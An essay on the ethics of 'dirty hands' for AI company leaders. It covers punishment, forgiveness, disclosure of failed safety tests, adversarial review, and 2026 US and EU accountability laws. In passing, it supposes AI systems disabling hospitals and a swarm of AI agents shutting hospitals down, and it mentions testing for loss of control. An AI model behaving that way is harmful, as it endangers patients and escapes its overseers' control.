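Walzer still preferred Camus's view to the others because it makes us imagine a penalty that fits the crime, and so look closely at the crime. Prison seems absurd for an AI leader who cut everybody's risk from 12% to 10%, but a token fine would insult the 8 billion people she exposed to a 5% chance of death. Making her give up whatever she earned by building seems more fitting, since she would then not profit from a danger that other people had to bear.

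### Whether anyone may punish the right choice

The philosophers Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels accept that people can have dirty hands but deny that anyone should punish them for it. De Wijze (2012) sets out their case in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’* before rejecting it. Levy argues that if we punish a politician because punishing has good results, we have accepted that results decide what is right. But then the politician, who got the best result available, did nothing wrong. Levy's first step doesn't follow, because a parent may ground a teenager to teach him something without believing that results settle every moral question.

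Levy's other argument is better. A person can do wrong without deserving blame, for example by breaking a rule she had no way of knowing about. Levy thinks a person deserves blame only if she could have avoided doing wrong, and that a politician who faces two wrongs could not. If she isn't to blame, she doesn't deserve punishment, so there is no case for retribution. Levy would have society confront what happened and compensate the victims in the name of everyone who benefited. Meisels, who writes about torture in democracies facing terrorism, compares punishing a leader who acted in good faith and with proper caution to punishing the innocent.

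Levy's argument is a weaker defense for an AI leader than for Walzer's politician. The bombs were already in the apartment buildings when the politician arrived, but the AI leader could have avoided blame by staying out of the field, just as Williams's chemist George could have turned down the laboratory job. Meisels's point still applies, though, because it would be odd to punish someone for taking the better option when we would have been glad that they took it.

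De Wijze agrees that the usual reasons for punishment do not apply to a leader with dirty hands. We cannot punish her to stop her from repeating an act we would want her to repeat. She does not straightforwardly deserve punishment either, since she did the right thing from the right motive, and it is hard to devise a punishment that also expresses gratitude. He therefore offers three other grounds for punishing her.

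The first is catharsis, which de Wijze adapts from the legal scholar Stephen Garvey. Garvey thinks that wrongdoers can return to their community by repenting, apologising, making amends and doing penance. Only penance carries over easily to dirty hands, because repentance normally includes a resolution never to do the thing again. If the person acted in a public or professional role, de Wijze wants the penance to be public and the proper authorities to enforce it. This makes punishment a kind of therapy, which seems a poor reason to impose it on someone who does not want it. An executive who feels no guilt would either escape punishment or be punished to relieve a feeling she does not have.

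Another ground for punishment is that it recognises the evil the victims suffered. De Wijze draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who holds that a wrong reaches beyond the deed to the person who suffers it. A leader can easily persuade herself that those she harmed mattered less, or that she had no choice and so did them no wrong, and a penalty corrects her. This is De Wijze's most persuasive ground, but it shows only that somebody must recognise the victims, and there may be better ways to do that. Nick, in *Do Dirty Handed Public Officials Owe Reparations*, complains that writers on dirty hands have made the victims an afterthought. If the aim is recognition, it makes sense to ask the victims what would count. The families of thirty patients who died when an AI system disabled their hospital might care less about a fine than about the chief executive coming to their town to answer questions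 for a day.

De Wijze's last ground is causal responsibility. Oedipus killed his father unknowingly, yet he blinded himself and went into exile, and de Wijze thinks his sense of pollution was fitting. He cites Williams's lorry driver for the same purpose. But few people would let a court fine a careful lorry driver for an accident, so this ground would justify too much. An AI leader knows the risk she is taking, so we can hold her responsible without stretching the idea of responsibility.

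Punishing such leaders is also difficult in practice. A criminal court that accepts a justification acquits the defendant, and de Wijze knows of no place in criminal law for punishing a justified wrong. He mentions other penalties, including election defeat, social ostracism, removal from office and resignation. AI leaders don't stand for election, and although a board can dismiss its leader, it may be more likely to do so for falling behind in the AI race than for taking part in it.

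Walzer ended his article by worrying that we cannot punish the liar and killer without getting our own hands dirty. In *Punishing “Dirty Hands”*, de Wijze (2018) fears an infinite regress, in which those who punish must themselves be punished. He discusses Captain Vere in Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, who has a young sailor hanged for striking and accidentally killing the man who falsely accused him. On this reading, Vere was justified but did a grave injustice and felt it for the rest of his life. The philosopher Leo Zaibert concludes from the story that no punisher is ever fully innocent. De Wijze replies that only serious violations should count against innocence, because otherwise the idea becomes useless. If so, a mild penalty stops the regress, because an official who makes an executive forfeit some shares does not get dirty hands, even though whoever hangs Billy Budd may.

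### Forgiveness without blame

Citizens may not want to punish a leader who did wrong for good reasons, but they can hardly act as if nothing had happened. In *To Punish or to Forgive?*, Roadevin (2019) suggests a response between the two. She argues that blame is unfair because people with dirty hands do wrong through no fault of their own. We can still hold them to their obligations, and then offer a "no-fault forgiveness" that disapproves of the act without blaming the person.

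In *Forgiveness and Politics*, Digeser (1998) is wary of forgiving leaders with dirty hands, because politicians who expect forgiveness will find it easier to pass off immoral acts as necessary. He would rather citizens stay distant from their government and suspicious of it.

Roadevin's idea of responsibility without fault suits the cautious firm because the public can tell the firm's leader that she owes them an explanation and better protection without deciding whether anyone should blame her. Forgiveness is a poor fit, at least for now, because people usually forgive what is over, and an AI company releases a new model every few months. A leader whom the public had forgiven for the last model could reasonably expect forgiveness for the next, which is what Digeser feared.

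### What a penalty would deter

The practical objection to penalties is that they might discourage the choice we want a leader to make. Walzer's candidate could refuse the corrupt deal if he knew he would go to prison for it, and the worse man would win. But Walzer also observed that politicians may be mistaken in thinking their crimes ought to be committed, and he wanted the stakes high enough to stop them from breaking rules too quickly or too often.

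Which effect is larger depends on what the leader gains from the act. Let *d* be the number of percentage points by which building reduces the total risk, *g* the value she puts on her own wealth and fame from building, and *k* the penalty. We can measure all three in points of risk, though nobody's greed is really so easy to measure. She builds if

d + g > k

Suppose her private gain is worth 3 points and there is no penalty. She will build whenever *d* is above −3, so she would go ahead even if building raised the total risk from 12% to 14%. A penalty worth 3 points cancels her gain, and she builds only when doing so makes people safer. A penalty worth 6 points is too harsh, because she would build only if the total fell below 9%. In the running case it falls to 10%, so she would stay out and leave everyone facing 12%.

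So a penalty that only takes away the profit should not deter a leader who is building for the public's sake. It may deter one who is building for the money, but that is acceptable. Uncertainty about *d* is the harder problem, because a leader who has given up her profit can still be wrong about the risk.

The law can help with that by instead punishing a leader for skipping tests, hiding a near miss or giving the public a lower estimate of the risk than she gives her board. None of these is part of choosing the lesser evil, so punishing them does not deter leaders from making the right choice. It also needs no special theory of punishment, since carelessness and deceit are ordinary faults. But the law has to catch them early, because no court can try anyone after an extinction, and a penalty that depends on one happening would deter nobody.

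### Answering before the verdict

Much of the dispute between Levy and de Wijze matters less once we separate punishing leaders from making them answer for their choices. In England, independent investigators examine every fatal police shooting, including those that save a hostage. The officer has to explain what he saw, what he tried first and why he fired. The investigators do not assume that he did wrong. They may clear him, recommend a change in training or find evidence of a crime.

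An AI leader should answer in the same way whether or not building was justified, because nobody can know if it was until she has explained herself. Levy's argument doesn't exempt her, since a blameless person can still give an account. The people asking may also need to act on what they hear. Delaying a release while they examine the evidence no more punishes the company than grounding a pilot during a crash investigation punishes the pilot.

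Accountability requires someone with the right to see a company's records and the power to act on what is in them. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him, Amodei answered candidly, but Cooper, as a television interviewer, had no right to see the company's records and no power to stop its next model.

### Clean gloves

A leader can answer only for what people know about. The political theorist Richard Bellamy has argued that politicians with dirty hands should sometimes wear "clean gloves", that is, conceal what they did. He reasons that politics always involves conflict, so politicians will fall short of the ideals of liberal democracy, and if they admit it every time, citizens may lose faith in ideals that are worth keeping. Dennis Thompson had already argued the opposite, that officials who hide a wrong from citizens have "doubly dirty hands".

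Suppose the cautious firm has promised never to release a model that fails a certain safety test. A model narrowly fails it just as a reckless rival is about to launch something worse. The leader releases the model, judging that this will draw customers away from the rival. If she admits breaking the promise, other companies may drop the same test and say that even the cautious firm ignores it. By Bellamy's reasoning, she should keep quiet so that the standard survives.

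Bellamy has a point, since a rule may last longer if people break it in secret. But the leader's silence misleads everybody who relies on the test, from hospitals to rival engineers, about how dangerous the model is. It also protects her and mostly serves her company's reputation, whereas Bellamy was defending the reputation of democracy. She may also be wrong that the release was necessary, and nobody will correct her if she stays silent.

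Thompson therefore has the better case, but a company need not publish everything at once. If the failed test showed how to make the model attack a power station, publishing the details would help attackers. Researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. An AI leader could similarly tell a regulator on the day of the decision, announce straight away that the model had failed a test, and release the details once the danger had passed. She should not choose the publication date after seeing how the gamble turned out.

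### Ignatieff's adversaries

Michael Ignatieff, who later led Canada's Liberal Party, accepted in *The Lesser Evil* (2004) that democracies fighting terrorism may have to use bad means, such as detention without trial, to prevent something worse. But he argued that they must justify these means openly. His tests include whether a measure respects human dignity, whether it works and whether officials tried milder ones first. He also wanted legislators and judges to examine each measure in adversarial argument, beforehand if possible and otherwise as soon as the emergency allows.

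The word "adversarial" matters most for an AI company. People who fear an attack, or a rival, are poor judges of arguments for using force against it. Someone who wants such an argument to fail will find weaknesses those people miss. Companies do employ people to attack their models, but that is different from challenging the decision to release them.

To meet Ignatieff's standard, the cautious firm would have to publish its case for building, including the figures of 12%, 5% and 5%. An opponent with access to the same records would argue that the rivals are further behind than the firm thinks, or that the firm never seriously tried to reach an agreement. Someone other than the firm would decide. The opponent would need money and expertise, and should not depend on the firm for either, because an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to go easy on the firm.

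The hearing would take time, and the leader may say that rivals will use that time to catch up. Ignatieff's allowance for emergencies covers decisions that have to be made in hours, so it hardly applies to a model that took months to train, since the hearing could take place during the training.

### Gross's lawbreakers

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross made a bolder proposal. He would leave the law unchanged in an emergency and let officials break it when they believe they must, on condition that they say openly what they did. The public may then ratify the act, for instance through a pardon, a jury's refusal to convict or a law that protects the official from claims, or it may reject the act and let the courts punish her. Most lawyers would rather expand the law in an emergency so that whatever officials have to do remains legal, but Gross thought that the law never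 quite returns to its earlier limits.

In 1861 Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention, without waiting for Congress. He defended himself in a message to Congress that July, and in 1863 Congress passed a law authorising such suspensions. An official in Lincoln's position does not know whether the public will support her, and Gross thought this uncertainty was an advantage because it makes her think hard before acting. She may have to face a real court, like Walzer's civil disobedient but unlike his politician with dirty hands.

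Gross's model doesn't fit the basic decision to build AI. The cautious firm breaks no law, so there is nothing to ratify. A vote afterwards would also come too late to matter if the gamble failed, and if it succeeded, people might approve of the leader only because they had survived. By then millions of them would depend on the product at work and find it hard to vote no. Gross also had in mind officials who answer to one nation, but the people exposed to the firm's risk live in every nation.

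The model works better for an emergency within a regulated industry. Suppose the law forbids companies to use a new AI system outside the laboratory until a regulator approves it. On a Saturday night, a swarm of another company's AI agents starts shutting down hospitals, and the cautious firm has an unapproved system that could find and close the security gaps they are using. The leader deploys it, calls the regulator within the hour, preserves every record and switches the system off when told to. She has broken the law, but she may have been right to do so. A court or legislature can judge that afterwards, and she should accept a penalty if it disagrees with her.

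Pachocki's argument for building defensive systems is strongest in a case like this. But it does not justify a company deciding years ahead that an emergency will come and treating itself as exempt in the meantime.

### Who can call an AI leader to account in late 2026

American states have done more than Congress to make AI companies answerable. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for outside audits.

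Amodei supported all three laws. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so lawmakers were likely to impose pointless rules and miss the real dangers. Making companies disclose their tests and incidents would produce evidence for better laws later. He now thinks disclosure is not enough. A company that writes a weak plan and follows it can comply with California's law. The state can demand reasons for a change to the plan but cannot reject them.

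The fines are also small. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's share sale raised more than 80,000 times as much as a $1 million fine.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the limit is $1.5 billion. But withdrawing a model from Europe does not stop the company from training a more dangerous one in California, and Europeans need protection from that too, because an extinction would also kill them.

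The heads of six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies will police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The next day an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the industry. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and take them to court over unfair or deceptive business practices, but no statute makes it responsible for deciding whether a risk to humanity is worth taking.

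The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in September may learn more than any of these officials, since they work inside the companies. But they are there by invitation, so the companies can limit their access, and thezvi has complained that the evaluators received less than the companies had pledged.

| Arrangement | Who can demand reasons | Who can impose consequences | Who answers | Voice for the people exposed |
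|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State officials | Attorney general, through the courts | The firm | Anyone can report an incident; the law protects staff who raise concerns |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Attorney general, through the courts | The firm | Only through elected officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside auditors | State officials | The firm | Only through elected officials |
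| EU powers over general-purpose models | European Commission | European Commission | The firm | Indirect, and only for Europeans |
| White House accord | The firm's own auditor and board | Nobody, by law | The firm | None |
| FTC probe | The agency | The agency and the courts | The firm, and sometimes its executives | Consumers can complain |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, as far as the firm allows | Nobody, beyond what publicity achieves | The firm | None |

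Firms bear nearly all the accountability for their leaders' choices. In Anthony Trollope's novel *The Way We Live Now*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lady Carbury says of a grand swindler that "one cannot measure such men by the ordinary rule", because he may make millions of people rich and happy. Executives get some of the same exemption when their companies pay their fines. Shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who made the choice may hardly notice it.

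The FTC has occasionally gone further. After a data breach at Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, its 2023 order bound the chief executive personally, requiring him to set up a security programme at certain companies he might run in future. American law also requires the chief executives of listed companies to certify the companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

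A legislature could borrow this for AI. Before each major release, the chief executive would sign a statement giving her honest estimate of the risk, the evidence behind it and the alternatives she tried. She would commit an offence if she signed a statement she knew to be false or had not bothered to check, but not if she chose to build or was wrong after careful work. This fits the distinction between a leader who chose a lesser evil and one who was careless, and it would leave a record that an opponent could use.

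Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside tests, backed by a government power to block models, would fill a different gap. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. He wants safeguards against political favouritism, which are essential because officials could use the same power to punish a company the president dislikes. The proposal is much closer to Ignatieff's standard than anything in American law today. But it provides for testers rather than opponents who would argue against the company's decisions, and in his summary only the company is held to account.

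The last column of the table is the emptiest. A nurse in Nairobi cannot vote for California's attorney general or complain to the European Commission as an EU citizen, and she will not meet the evaluators. Governments could give people like her some influence through a treaty body that hears evidence from every country before the most dangerous systems go ahead, but no such body exists. Without waiting for a law, an AI leader can let the evaluators publish without her approval and sign the statement of risk. When a foreign parliament asks her to explain what her company has done to that country's citizens, she can go herself, which Altman declined to do in Australia.
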